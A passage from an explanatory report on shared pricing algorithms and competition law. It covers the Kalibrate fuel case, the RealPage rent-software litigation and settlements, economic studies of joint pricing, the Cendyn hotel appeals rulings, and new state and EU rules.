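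Canada's Competition Bureau (2024) obtained a court order in July 2024 requiring Kalibrate to hand over records about its services to fuel stations. The Bureau wanted to know whether Kalibrate's pricing guidance, and the information it gave stations about their competitors, harmed competition. *Kalibrating A Consent Agreement* (2026), an analysis by the Canadian law firm McMillan, describes how the case ended in September 2026. The Bureau closed its inquiry into the pricing software after concluding that the software raised no issues, but it objected to a separate data product that gave competing retailers the prices and sales volumes of individual stations. Kalibrate agreed not to supply such information for ten years.

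The outcome is a reason not to assume that any widely used pricing program weakens competition. But it covers one company's product in one country, does not explain the German margins and provides no estimate of harm to drivers. *L'entente avec Kalibrate qualifie le partage de renseignements sur des tiers* (2026), by Blakes, another law firm, explains that the agreement is based on how Kalibrate designed, ran and promoted the data product. The Bureau did not claim that the product was likely to reduce competition substantially.

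In June 2026, drivers sued Kalibrate and several fuel retailers in a proposed class action in California (Rico, 2026, *Gas station owners have found a use case for AI, lawsuit says*). The drivers allege that the retailers gave Kalibrate confidential cost and volume data and control over their prices. They also allege that a "restoration" tool helps nearly all the stations in an area make large price rises at about the same time. If they are right, the price rises would look more like those in Perth than those in Germany, with software in place of a visible leader.

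Hudson Valley Post's *New York Gas Stations Sued Over Alleged AI Price-Fixing Scheme* describes a second proposed class action, which two drivers filed in Pennsylvania on 25 November 2026. The suit covers every state except California. Kalibrate says it keeps its customers' data separate and that competing retailers do not share pricing models. The plaintiffs have not proved their allegations in either case.

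The plaintiffs' estimates of the overcharge vary widely. The California complaint cites research that found an average increase of 6 cents per gallon, and up to 30 cents where many stations use such software. The lawyers in the Pennsylvania case put the corresponding figures at 4 and 19 cents. For comparison, the German increase of 3.2 euro cents per litre is about 12 euro cents per US gallon.

Blaze Media's *Is AI keeping your gas prices artificially high?* (2026), an article critical of Kalibrate, quotes the company's September 2024 guidance to customers, which recommended that small chains change prices by only two or three cents at a time to avoid setting off price wars. A station that follows this advice will undercut its rivals less, whatever its software has learned. Its price record would not show whether the restraint came from the program or from the manager who configured it.

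## Shared rent-pricing software and the RealPage cases

Before drivers sued Kalibrate, tenants and prosecutors in the United States made similar allegations about shared pricing software for apartments. Their main target was RealPage, a Texas company that sells rent-setting software to large landlords and, by its own estimate, has at least 80% of that market. The federal case against RealPage and much of the tenants' litigation ended in settlements, and neither court ruled on whether the allegations were true.

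### From landlords' data to a recommended rent

The federal government sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords in January 2025: Camden, Cortland, Cushman & Wakefield (with its subsidiary Pinnacle), Greystar, LivCor and Willow Bridge. The Department of Justice's amended complaint in *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) is the fullest public description of the software. It draws on internal documents and testimony, but it gives only the plaintiffs' account.

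Two of the products, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management (AIRM), covered about 3 million apartments. According to the Department, landlords who used them sent RealPage nightly data on the rents tenants had agreed to pay after discounts, the length and status of each lease, and the number of people who had visited or applied. Much of this never appears in public listings, which show asking rents for vacant apartments but nothing about renewals.

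RealPage allegedly added data from its other property-management products, which covered over 16 million apartments, and from more than 50,000 phone calls a month to landlords. The software could therefore draw on the leases of landlords who still set their rents by hand.

The Department describes how AIRM turned this data into a rent:

1. **Training.** RealPage used millions of leases and applications to estimate how supply and demand for apartments behave. It updated these estimates three or four times a year and applied them to all its clients.
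2. **Comparison.** For each group of similar apartments in a building, the software selected comparable buildings nearby and calculated a market range from their signed leases. It would not recommend a rent below the bottom of that range, but it could recommend one above the top.
3. **Forecast.** The software compared the number of leases the building had signed with the number it expected, and recommended a new rent if they differed. Even when leasing was on track, it recommended an increase if rents at comparable buildings had risen.
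4. **Size of the change.** It estimated how many leases the building would gain or lose at each possible rent, partly from the leases of other buildings.
5. **Individual apartments.** Once the manager had set a rent for the group, the software adjusted it for each apartment's features and for the length of the lease. If too many leases were due to end in the same month, it charged more for a new lease that would end then. This adjustment could only raise rents.

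The fifth step could also use data on when competitors' leases would end. This step applied whether or not the manager had accepted the recommendation, so the Department concludes that competitors' data would influence rents even at a building whose manager rejected every recommendation.

RealPage's third product, Lease Rent Options (LRO), worked differently. Each week, its users typed in competitors' rents, which they found on public websites or by contacting the competitors. Only a small number paid for a feature that supplied RealPage's survey data. Another company developed LRO, and RealPage bought it in December 2017.

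### Accepting or overriding the recommendation

Much of the complaint concerns how RealPage encouraged landlords to follow its recommendations, since a recommended rent affects tenants only if the landlord charges it. Every morning, a property manager could accept the recommended rent, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one. The manager could accept many recommendations at once but had to justify each rejection separately, with a business reason that the software could not have taken into account.

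A RealPage pricing adviser then reviewed the rejections. If the adviser disagreed, the question went to the manager's supervisor. Some landlords used their own staff for this job, but RealPage required those employees to take its training course and pass an exam.

Landlords could also let the software accept its own recommendations. By default, it accepted changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week. The Department alleges that RealPage told its advisers to persuade reluctant landlords to turn this feature on with both limits set to zero. The feature would then have no effect, but the advisers would only have to get the landlord to raise the limits later.

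Landlords seem to have followed the software less closely than many accounts suggest. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) cites a press report that managers accepted 80% to 90% of recommended rents. The Department's figure for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023 is 40% to 50%, counting a rent as accepted if it was within 1% of the recommendation. The Department also reports that over 85% of rents were within 5%, but this is a weak test, because a manager who ignored the software and kept the previous day's rent would pass whenever the recommended change was smaller than 5%.

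The complaint also alleges direct contacts between landlords. In September 2020, for example, Camden's director of revenue management allegedly asked Greystar and LivCor about their rent increases for renewing tenants. Camden then raised its cap on such increases to match LivCor's gains. If the landlords exchanged plans, any rise in rents may have come partly from the managers' conversations rather than the algorithm.

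The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Sues RealPage* quotes a landlord who said that using other subscribers' data to suggest rents was "classic price fixing". The quotation is widely repeated, but according to the amended complaint, the landlord was discussing a different RealPage product.

### The companies' answers

RealPage has told customers that a building's own supply and demand matter much more than a competitor's rents. The company says that its software uses aggregated, anonymised data to estimate how sensitive renters are to price, and that landlords can follow, change or ignore the rent it recommends. ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation preceded the lawsuits, quotes a RealPage lawyer as saying that the company's use of data has led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

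The landlords that settled with tenants deny all wrongdoing. Greystar, the country's largest landlord, also admitted no wrongdoing in its federal settlement and said it accepted the deal to clarify how the government interprets the law.

Others in the industry point out that an empty apartment earns nothing. AAMD's *The Myth Of Computerized Price Fixing In Rental Housing* explains that the programs recommend lower rents when apartments stay vacant longer. This is a good answer to the claim that the software only raises rents, but it does not settle whether rents were still higher than if each landlord had priced independently.

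Another defence is that too few landlords use the software for it to control rents. RealClearMarkets' *Why Algorithmic Pricing Rather Benefits Consumers* (2024) puts its share at no more than 35% of rented multifamily properties even in the markets where it is most common. But tenants choose among nearby buildings, and use varies greatly within cities. In the ten cities that Calder-Wang and Kim studied most closely, it ranged from about 3% to 69% of apartments across areas, leaving out the most extreme 5% of areas at each end. Landlords who control only part of a market can also gain by not competing with each other, although a smaller group can raise rents less.

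### Why no retaliation is needed

The Q-learning agents in the simulations kept prices high through a reward-punishment scheme, because each agent set its own price and could otherwise have gained by undercutting. A shared pricing algorithm can raise prices more directly. For example, one vendor might recommend prices to both firms in the earlier market, where each firm's sales equal 10, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price.

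If the vendor works out the best price for each firm separately, it assumes that a firm loses two sales for every unit it adds to its price, and it recommends 3.33, the one-shot equilibrium price. If it works out the best price for both firms moving together, it assumes that each loses only one sale per unit, and it recommends the monopoly price of 5. The two versions of the software could be identical except for the assumed number of lost sales.

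Calder-Wang and Kim cannot tell whether RealPage's software uses the demand facing each building or the less price-sensitive demand facing all its users as a group, and they treat this as the open question about RealPage.

A firm that overrode the recommended price of 5 and charged 3.75 would earn 28.1 instead of 25, so it still has an incentive to undercut. But a landlord may not know about the extra profit, because it relies on the software to estimate what a lower rent would earn. The alleged pressure to comply also discourages the manager from undercutting, since the manager has to write a justification and may have to defend it to a supervisor.

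Harrington argues that a vendor might not recommend such prices, because it wants to win customers and a landlord gains more from software that finds the best rent for that landlord alone. Calder-Wang and Kim acknowledge this argument but suggest that coordinated recommendations could help a vendor keep customers, since each landlord's gains would grow as more landlords signed up.

A vendor could also recommend the higher price by mistake. If it estimated demand from periods when neighbouring rents rose together, the estimate would have the omitted-variable bias described earlier, and the error would affect many landlords at once. An investigator who read the code might find only an ordinary calculation of the most profitable rent. To find the error, the investigator would have to compare the demand estimate with what happens when a single building changes its rent.

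Pooled data can change rents even if the software maximises each landlord's profit separately and estimates demand correctly. A landlord who learns early that demand is changing will raise rents if it is rising and lower them if it is falling. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to separate this effect from collusion and criticise recent antitrust actions for equating data pooling with price-fixing.

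### Testing efficiency against coordination

Calder-Wang and Kim's study provides the most detailed evidence on how the software affected rents. They used archived surveys, press releases and social media to identify which management companies used which software, so they did not have to infer its use from prices, as the researchers who studied German fuel stations did. They then combined this record with annual rents and occupancy rates for large apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about 25% of the buildings and 34% of the apartments used the software.

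They first compared buildings that used pricing software with similar buildings in the same city that did not. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, the buildings with software charged lower rents and had fewer vacancies. During the recovery, from 2014 to 2016, they charged higher rents and had more vacancies. Coordination would have kept rents high in the recession too, so the lower rents are strong evidence that the software helped landlords respond to demand, as RealPage claims.

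The higher rents during the recovery fit both explanations, so the researchers also compared neighbourhoods within cities. Where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had more vacancies. Quicker responses to demand cannot explain this by themselves, because as more buildings adopt the software, those responses should move rents and occupancy in the same direction. Differences in costs could still explain it.

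The third step was to test directly whether landlords using the same software priced as one firm. The researchers could not see landlords' costs, so they could not calculate the markup (rent minus cost) from the rent alone. They took the following steps in ten cities:

1. They estimated from renters' choices how many tenants each building would lose to every other building if it raised its rent.
2. They calculated the markup that each landlord would charge to maximise its own profit, and the larger markup it would charge to maximise the joint profit of everyone using the same software.
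3. They subtracted each markup from the actual rent, which gave two estimates of the landlord's cost.
4. They checked which estimate was less related to factors that should affect markups but not costs, such as how closely competing buildings resemble each other.

For 2009 to 2017, the test favoured joint profit over individual profit for RealPage's users and, separately, for LRO's. The test statistics were 2.93 and 2.67, both above the 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. The researchers found no significant evidence of coordination between users of the two products. For 2018 and 2019, after RealPage had bought LRO, the statistic for all users together was 1.48, which is inconclusive. The researchers think this is because RealPage kept the two products separate.

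The researchers estimate that joint pricing raised markups by an average of $25 per apartment a month in 2019, or $53 if all of RealPage's customers had priced as one group. They apply the lower figure to 4.2 million apartments nationwide, which comes to about $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year, though the paper gives the annual total as $1.5 billion. They consider their estimate a lower bound because other landlords would probably have raised their rents in response.

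The test shows only which of two explanations fits better, and both could be wrong. It also treats rents as separate decisions, although a landlord who leases an apartment today gives up the chance to lease it at a higher rent next month. The rent data are annual and record only the management company each building had in 2019. The researchers stress that they did not detect any act of coordination and cannot say whether the prices were illegal.

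The result for LRO is especially hard to interpret. If the Department's description is right, most LRO users did not receive competitors' confidential lease data, yet the evidence of joint pricing is almost as strong for them as for RealPage's own users. A common algorithm may be able to raise rents without pooled lease data. Alternatively, the test may be detecting something else that users of the same software have in common. The researchers partly addressed this by repeating the test while treating buildings under the same management company as one firm, and the results for 2009 to 2017 held.

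### The White House estimate

In December 2024, the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, published a much larger estimate. According to *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, a summary by the advocacy group National Low Income Housing Coalition, the council estimated an average of $70 a month for each apartment in a building that uses the software, and over $3.8 billion in total for 2023.

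The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) covers only the effect of coordination on rents, so its $70 figure excludes the software's other effects, such as any savings from better pricing.

The method depends on how sensitive renters are to price. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) starts from estimates in a 2024 draft of Calder-Wang and Kim's study. In that draft, a building that raised its rent by 1% on its own lost 4.79% of its tenants, but if all the buildings raised rents by 1% at the same time, together they lost only 1.93%. The Council assumed that landlords using the software faced a sensitivity between these two figures, depending on how many apartments in the area used it.

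Suppose a quarter of the apartments use the software. The sensitivity is then a quarter of the way from 4.79 to 1.93, or about 4.08. In the standard model, a landlord's markup as a share of rent is 1 divided by this number, so it rises from about 21% to 25%. In this simplified version, a landlord who would have charged $1,430 charges about $1,500. The difference of about $70 is similar to the Council's average.

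The calculation assumes that users of the software price jointly, so it cannot be evidence that they do. The Council also acknowledges that its sensitivities do not change with the level of rents or with the response of other landlords.

Calder-Wang and Kim have since revised the two sensitivities to 3.26 and 1.30. Using these figures in the simplified calculation above would raise the difference from $70 to about $120, so the revision does not explain why the researchers' own estimate is only $25. Part of the gap comes from the years studied, and part from treating RealPage and LRO as separate groups. Calder-Wang and Kim also estimated how renters move between individual buildings, whereas the Council used only the share of apartments with the software. On average, 79% of renters who leave a building in the data choose a home outside the data. Only some of the rest move to a building with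 the same software, which limits what the software's users can gain by not competing.

The lower estimate is better supported because it comes from a test that could have favoured individual pricing. High occupancy is another reason to expect a modest effect, since a nearly full building cannot take in many of its neighbours' tenants anyway. Neither figure reliably measures what any particular tenant overpaid.

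### Decrees and settlements

Several defendants settled the federal case through consent decrees, which are court orders whose terms the parties negotiate. Cortland settled first, in January 2025. According to the Department of Justice, it had to stop using rent-setting software from outside companies or accept a compliance monitor, and could no longer use certain competitor data in its own software. Greystar agreed to settle in August 2025. A judge entered the final decree for LivCor in the summer of 2026, according to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (1 July 2026).

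RealPage and the Department proposed their own decree on 24 November 2025. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported on 19 May 2026 that the judge had approved it. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, paid no penalty and agreed to cooperate with prosecutors against the landlords still in the case.

The decree did not end the states' claims. Ten states had joined the federal lawsuit, and North Carolina's case was still active when the judge approved the decree, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. North Carolina alleges that landlords used RealPage to set rents for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas. Greystar settled with several states for $7 million in 2025. More Perfect Union's *DOJ Takes Aim at RealPage* notes that the attorneys general of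 Arizona and Washington, D.C., had filed their own complaints before the federal lawsuit.

Tenants began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022, and the courts combined their cases in Tennessee. On 15 October 2026 the judge approved settlements worth $359,925,000 (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). They cover people who rented between October 2018 and November 2025 in an apartment building licensed to use RealPage's software. Tenants have until 29 January 2027 to file a claim, according to their lawyers (Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld, 2026).

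The settlement approval does not by itself show that the tenants' case is over for every defendant, or that RealPage is out of it. The order that Strupp (2026) quotes in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* dismisses the case only "as to the Settling Defendants", although the article's title suggests that the whole case has ended. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, likewise describes agreements with "certain Defendants".

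The settlement total doesn't measure the harm either, because the defendants paid partly to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. If Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of $105 million a month in higher rents is right, the settlements, before legal fees, equal about three and a half months of that increase.

### What the RealPage decree changes

The decree allows RealPage to sell rent-setting software but restricts the data and features it can use. The table combines the main terms from the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires RealPage End Sharing Competitively Sensitive Information* and the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *Algorithmic pricing under pressure*.

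| Alleged practice | Under the decree |
|---|---|
| Training on competitors' current leases | Nonpublic training data must be at least 12 months old |
| Using competitors' nonpublic data in daily recommendations | Banned, even in anonymised form, with narrow and temporary exceptions |
| Learning local patterns of demand from pooled data | Specified models may not identify patterns for areas smaller than a state |
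| Automatic acceptance with preset limits | The landlord must set the limits |
| Features that restrict rent cuts | RealPage must remove or redesign them |
| Telephone surveys of competing landlords | Banned |

RealPage also may not discuss pricing strategies, or market trends based on nonpublic data, at its meetings with landlords about the software. A court-appointed monitor checks compliance.

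The Department says the decree will help restore competition. RealPage says it formalises changes it had "already made or planned", so rents may not change much from the date of approval even if the restrictions matter. McQuade (2025) argues in the *Iowa Law Review* that existing antitrust law does not adequately address arrangements like RealPage's and that new laws should target their critical features. The decree binds only RealPage, but other vendors face separate lawsuits, and several cities have moved to ban such software.

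Whether the decree lowers rents depends on what raised them. If landlords charged more because they learned from the software what their rivals' tenants were paying that month, the data restrictions should help. Most leases last about a year, so data at least 12 months old reveal little about current rents. The changes to automatic acceptance should also make it easier for a landlord to set a rent other than the recommended one.

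The restrictions may achieve much less if the software underestimates how many tenants a building would lose by raising its rent alone. RealPage can still estimate demand from older leases across a whole state, and its recommendations could still be too high. The result for LRO is some evidence for this, because its users seem to have priced jointly with little access to pooled lease data. To rule this out, the monitor would need to check which demand estimate the software uses, as well as where the data came from.

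The restrictions could also hurt tenants. Buildings with the software cut rents faster during the recession, and Calder-Wang and Kim warn regulators to preserve that benefit. If current data from other buildings made those cuts possible, software without such data may be slower to lower rents in the next downturn. Repeating Calder-Wang and Kim's analysis with rents from before and after the changes would show whether landlords still price as a group and whether they have become slower to respond to falling demand.

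## When use of a pricing algorithm counts as an agreement in law

The settlements over rent software did not resolve when competitors who use the same pricing algorithm have an agreement with each other. Two federal appeals courts have ruled in cases about hotel software from the company Cendyn. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit, which covers Nevada and other western states, upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit by visitors to Las Vegas. In July 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, revived a similar lawsuit over casino-hotels in Atlantic City.

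### What Section 1 requires

To win a case under Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890), the main US law against price-fixing, a plaintiff must show that separate firms made an agreement and that the agreement restrained competition unreasonably. The Third Circuit's opinion in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026) lists the phrases that judges use for an agreement, including a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". The agreement need not be written, and it counts even if some of the firms break it. A firm that decides on its own to charge a high price does not violate Section 1.

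For most agreements, judges weigh the harm to competition against the benefits, an approach known as the rule of reason. But agreements between competitors to fix prices are illegal per se, so the court does not ask whether they did harm. A plaintiff therefore gains a great deal by showing that the agreement was between competitors.

Parallel high prices do not prove an agreement, because firms can arrive at them separately. Two fuel stations on the same road may each know that the other would match a price cut within minutes, so neither cuts its price. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and it is legal. It includes much of what economists call tacit collusion, but it differs from what lawyers call a tacit agreement, which firms reach without putting it into words. A tacit agreement to fix prices is illegal.

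A plaintiff who relies on circumstantial evidence to prove an agreement needs more than parallel prices. Courts call this additional evidence "plus factors". The Third Circuit names three: a motive to conspire, conduct against a firm's own interests, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances. The first two often prove little in a market with few sellers, because those sellers always have a motive to keep prices high and may avoid undercutting each other simply because they expect rivals to respond.

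Both hotel rulings came before any evidence had been gathered. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether they make an illegal agreement plausible. Neither court decided whether the hotels fixed prices.

### Coordination through a supplier

Competitors can reach an agreement through a company that deals with all of them. Lawyers compare this to a wheel, in which the company is the hub, its contracts with the competitors are the spokes, and the agreement among the competitors is the rim.

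Five hotels that license the same software have each made a contract with the vendor, but they have not necessarily agreed on anything with each other. An agreement among the hotels, the "rim" of the wheel, would exist if each committed to charging the recommended rates on the understanding that the others would do the same. They could form that understanding without meeting, for example if the vendor told each of them what the others had promised. If there is a rim, the per se rule applies because competitors have fixed prices, but otherwise a court has only the separate contracts to consider.

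### The Las Vegas ruling

According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, reproduced on FindLaw, the Las Vegas hotels continuously sent Cendyn their room prices and occupancy. Cendyn's software recommended rates at least once a day, and a hotel could let it post them automatically. Hotels did not have to follow the recommendations, though staff needed special permission to override a rate. A companion product collected competitors' public prices.

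The plaintiffs claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its recommendations. The trial judge found too little to support this claim, and the plaintiffs dropped it on appeal. The appeals court therefore considered only whether the separate licences, taken together, restrained competition.

The court held that they did not. Under a licence, the hotel had to pay and Cendyn had to supply software, but the hotel remained free to set its own rates. The judges compared Cendyn to a market-research firm. If several hotels learn from the same researcher that guests like to sleep late, they may all start charging for late check-out, but each still wants to win guests from the others.

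The court limited its ruling in three footnotes. Its analysis might have been different if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information among them. If hotels agreed with each other to follow the recommendations, the fact that the recommendations were optional would not be a defense. The court also did not decide whether a firm restrains trade by giving a third party binding control of its prices.

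The plaintiffs alleged that each hotel gave Cendyn nonpublic data, but not that one hotel's data affected another hotel's recommended rate. The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, wanted the case reheard. Its *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* describes the complaint as concerning an algorithm that used the hotels' confidential pricing information. That description fits either software that pools the hotels' data or software that keeps each hotel's data separate.

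The Ninth Circuit refused a rehearing on 11 December 2025 (Law360, *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*), and the Supreme Court declined to take the case on 20 April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*, 2026). The Supreme Court's refusal does not mean that the justices agreed with the ruling.

### The Atlantic City ruling

The Atlantic City plaintiffs alleged that the software pooled confidential data from competing hotels. They said it used each hotel's current prices and occupancy, along with the same data from its competitors, to recommend rates several times a day. They also alleged that each hotel knew this and knew that the others knew it too.

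They also alleged that the hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations. Staff were supposed to override a rate only in cases of "need and extreme circumstances", and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often its staff did. The 90% figure needs checking against real records, because the Las Vegas plaintiffs took the same number from Cendyn's marketing, and the acceptance rate widely reported for RealPage was about twice what prosecutors later found for new leases.

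A trial judge had dismissed the case in September 2024. She found that the complaint did not allege that the software pooled the hotels' data, and she noted that the hotels had adopted it over fourteen years and could still set their own prices. The Third Circuit read the complaint differently and held that plaintiffs do not have to explain how secret software works before they can examine it. The court gave little weight to the long adoption period because the alleged conspiracy began only once all the hotels were using the software. If the hotels had agreed to follow the software's recommendations, occasionally departing from them would not make the agreement legal.

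The appeals court also relied on the hotels' prices and occupancy. Between 2017 and 2019, their combined occupancy allegedly fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022, they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more. Casino-hotels have an unusually strong reason to fill their rooms because guests also gamble. In 2019, gambling brought in about 55% of the industry's revenue and rooms 19%. The judges concluded that the hotels would leave rooms empty at high rates only if they were confident that competitors would not undercut them, and wrote that they could "think of no other explanation".

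Even without any agreement, the software would recommend high rates if it underestimated how many guests a hotel would lose by raising its rates alone, as in the example of two firms that ignore each other's prices. Hard Rock, one of the defendants, also does not fit the pattern. It opened in 2018, its prices showed no clear trend, and its occupancy mostly rose. These are reasons to doubt that the plaintiffs will win, but their claim can be plausible without being the only possible explanation.

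The court did not hold that using the same software is illegal. The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the hotels, had asked whether filling stations would break the law by using the same spreadsheet with the same pricing formulas. The judges replied that the complaint alleged much more, including that the software took in confidential data and turned it into prices for competitors. They quoted Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who asked whether it would be acceptable for "a guy named Bob" to collect every firm's confidential pricing strategy and then tell them all what to charge.

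The Third Circuit has since refused to reconsider its decision, as Santoni (2026) reported in *Casinos Lose Bid For 3rd Circ. Redo In Room-Pricing Suit* on 5 October. The hotels can still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Otherwise it returns to the trial court, where the plaintiffs will need evidence for what they have so far only alleged.

### Whether the two rulings conflict

| | Las Vegas (Ninth Circuit) | Atlantic City (Third Circuit) |
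|---|---|---|
| Competitors' confidential data used in a hotel's recommended rate | Not alleged | Alleged |
| Acceptance of recommendations | 90% according to Cendyn's marketing, with no figure for these hotels | 90% by these hotels, with pressure not to override |
| Question on appeal | Do separate software licences restrain competition? | Did the hotels plausibly agree with each other through Cendyn? |
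| Result | Dismissal upheld | Case revived |

Law firms read the two decisions differently. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) says the Third Circuit broke from the Ninth, and Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see a possible route to the Supreme Court. But Paul, Weiss's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* notes that the Third Circuit was the first appeals court to directly address what plaintiffs must allege to support a hub-and-spoke claim of this kind.

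The Ninth and Third Circuit holdings are compatible. The Ninth Circuit accepted that an agreement among hotels to follow Cendyn's recommendations would be illegal, and the Third Circuit found such an agreement plausible on the facts alleged. The Third Circuit disagrees more clearly with the Nevada trial judge, who dismissed the hub-and-spoke claim in the Las Vegas case. The New Jersey trial judge followed her reasoning, but the Ninth Circuit never reviewed it.

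The two appeals courts view high room rates differently. The Las Vegas plaintiffs also complained that hotels had stopped trying to fill their rooms and charged more instead. The Ninth Circuit answered that maximising profit is how firms compete, whereas the Third Circuit saw a similar change as a sign of coordination. Part of the difference arises because the Las Vegas plaintiffs had abandoned a claim, so the Ninth Circuit had to assume that the hotels had no agreement with each other.

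Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus among courts that a claim of agreement among the software's users can survive only if the plaintiffs allege that confidential data was pooled. This is useful for predicting how early rulings may go, but pooling is not the legal definition of an agreement. Exchanging information is not automatically illegal, and competitors who promise each other to follow a vendor's prices are fixing prices even if the vendor uses only public data.

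### State laws on shared algorithms

Four states have passed laws about shared pricing software. California's applies to all industries, while the other three concern rents.

California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to recommend or influence prices (Troutman Pepper Locke, *Algorithmic Accountability*). Alston & Bird (2025) note that the definition has no exception for public data, so a tool that only reads competitors' websites can qualify.

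Using a common pricing algorithm is not illegal by itself. Under California's *AB 325*, a person breaks the law by using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy, or by coercing someone else to adopt the price it recommends. The ban on coercion could apply to a vendor that pressures its customers, even if those customers have no agreement with each other. Courts will have to decide whether override permissions or compliance scores amount to coercion.

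AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case, because a complaint has to make a conspiracy plausible but need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. *AB 325 and SB 763*, by Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, says the provision on conspiracies keeps the prohibited conduct the same and lowers the pleading standard. SB 763, the companion law, raises the maximum criminal fine for companies to $6 million.

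New Jersey goes further for housing. Its Forbidding the Algorithmic Inflation of Rent (FAIR) Act, signed on 20 July 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to Day Pitney's *New Jersey Enacts FAIR Act to Prohibit Algorithmic Rent-Setting Practices* (2026), landlords may not use software that processes competitors' nonpublic leasing information to set or recommend rents. Vendors may not use such software to coordinate rents among competing landlords. Greenberg Traurig's *New Jersey Enacts Algorithmic Rent-Setting Law* explains that either practice violates the state's antitrust act. A tenant would apparently not have to prove that the landlords agreed with each other, because using the software would itself be the violation.

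New York and Connecticut also restrict landlords' use of algorithmic software to set rents. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *New Jersey bans RealPage-style algorithmic rent-setting* (2026) lists New Jersey, New York, Connecticut and California as having banned the practice, but that overstates California's law, which still requires a conspiracy or coercion.

### Concerted practices in European law

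European Union law depends less on finding an agreement, because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits concerted practices. In these, firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Firms may still watch their rivals and adapt to what they do, but they may not coordinate through direct or indirect contact.

The EU's Court of Justice applied this to software in *Eturas* (2016). The administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent the agencies that used it a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts. The Court held that agencies which knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice, even without proof that they had spoken to each other. They could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that they had publicly distanced themselves from the message or reported it to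 the authorities.

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm is liable for the prices its algorithm sets, much as it is for the actions of an employee. The guidelines also warn that competitors can exchange sensitive information indirectly through a shared tool. Some form of contact between the firms is still needed for coordination to be illegal.

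### Three cases

In the first case, two hotels use a shared tool with pooled data. This is the strongest of the three cases in the United States, though the plaintiff must still prove that the hotels committed themselves to a common plan. The data flows help prove this, especially if each hotel knew that its competitors contributed data and followed the resulting prices. European authorities could treat the same facts as an indirect exchange of information. If the firms were landlords in New Jersey, using the tool would be illegal from July 2027.

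A shared pricing tool is harder to challenge when it does not pool competitors' data. Under the Las Vegas ruling, firms do not violate Section 1 by independently deciding to license the same software. New Jersey's ban on using competitors' nonpublic data would probably not apply either. A plaintiff would need evidence that the firms agreed to follow the tool's recommendations or, in California, that someone coerced them to do so.

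Prices could reach the monopoly level even if the vendor uses no confidential data, because it can estimate demand as if all its clients changed their prices together without such data. The Ninth Circuit's comparison with a market-research firm fits a vendor that works out the best price for each client separately, but not one that works out the best price for its clients as a group. A client of the second kind of vendor would still gain by undercutting the others, as the court's reasoning assumes, but it might not know that.

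In the third case, two firms independently buy learning agents, and the agents settle on high prices, as in the study by Calvano and colleagues. The managers have exchanged no information or promises and may not know why profits rose. They have no conscious commitment to a common scheme, and the firms have not had the kind of contact European law requires. If the managers later work out what the software is doing and separately decide to keep it, that is most likely conscious parallelism. There would be an ordinary agreement to prosecute only if they had discussed keeping it or had arranged to match their agents' settings.

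Economic evidence can help the defence. A forced-deviation test, which makes one algorithm cut its price, can point to a reward-punishment scheme if it finds the cut unprofitable. In court, the same finding would also explain why each firm kept its price high without any agreement. Economic evidence can instead hurt the defence of firms that misjudge demand, because their failure to undercut looks like conduct against self-interest.

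### Harrington's proposal

Harrington argues that current US law does not cover collusion by independent learning agents, and that it should. He starts with why the law focuses on agreements. When human managers sustain high prices by threatening to retaliate, the threat exists only in their heads. A court cannot inspect it, and would struggle to order managers not to think about how rivals will react. Communication between firms leaves evidence, so judges look for that instead.

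When a firm uses pricing software, its strategy is in the program. An investigator can read the code, or run it on invented market conditions and record the prices it sets. If the program contains a reward-punishment scheme, the investigator has found the threat of punishment directly and no longer needs to infer it from conversations.

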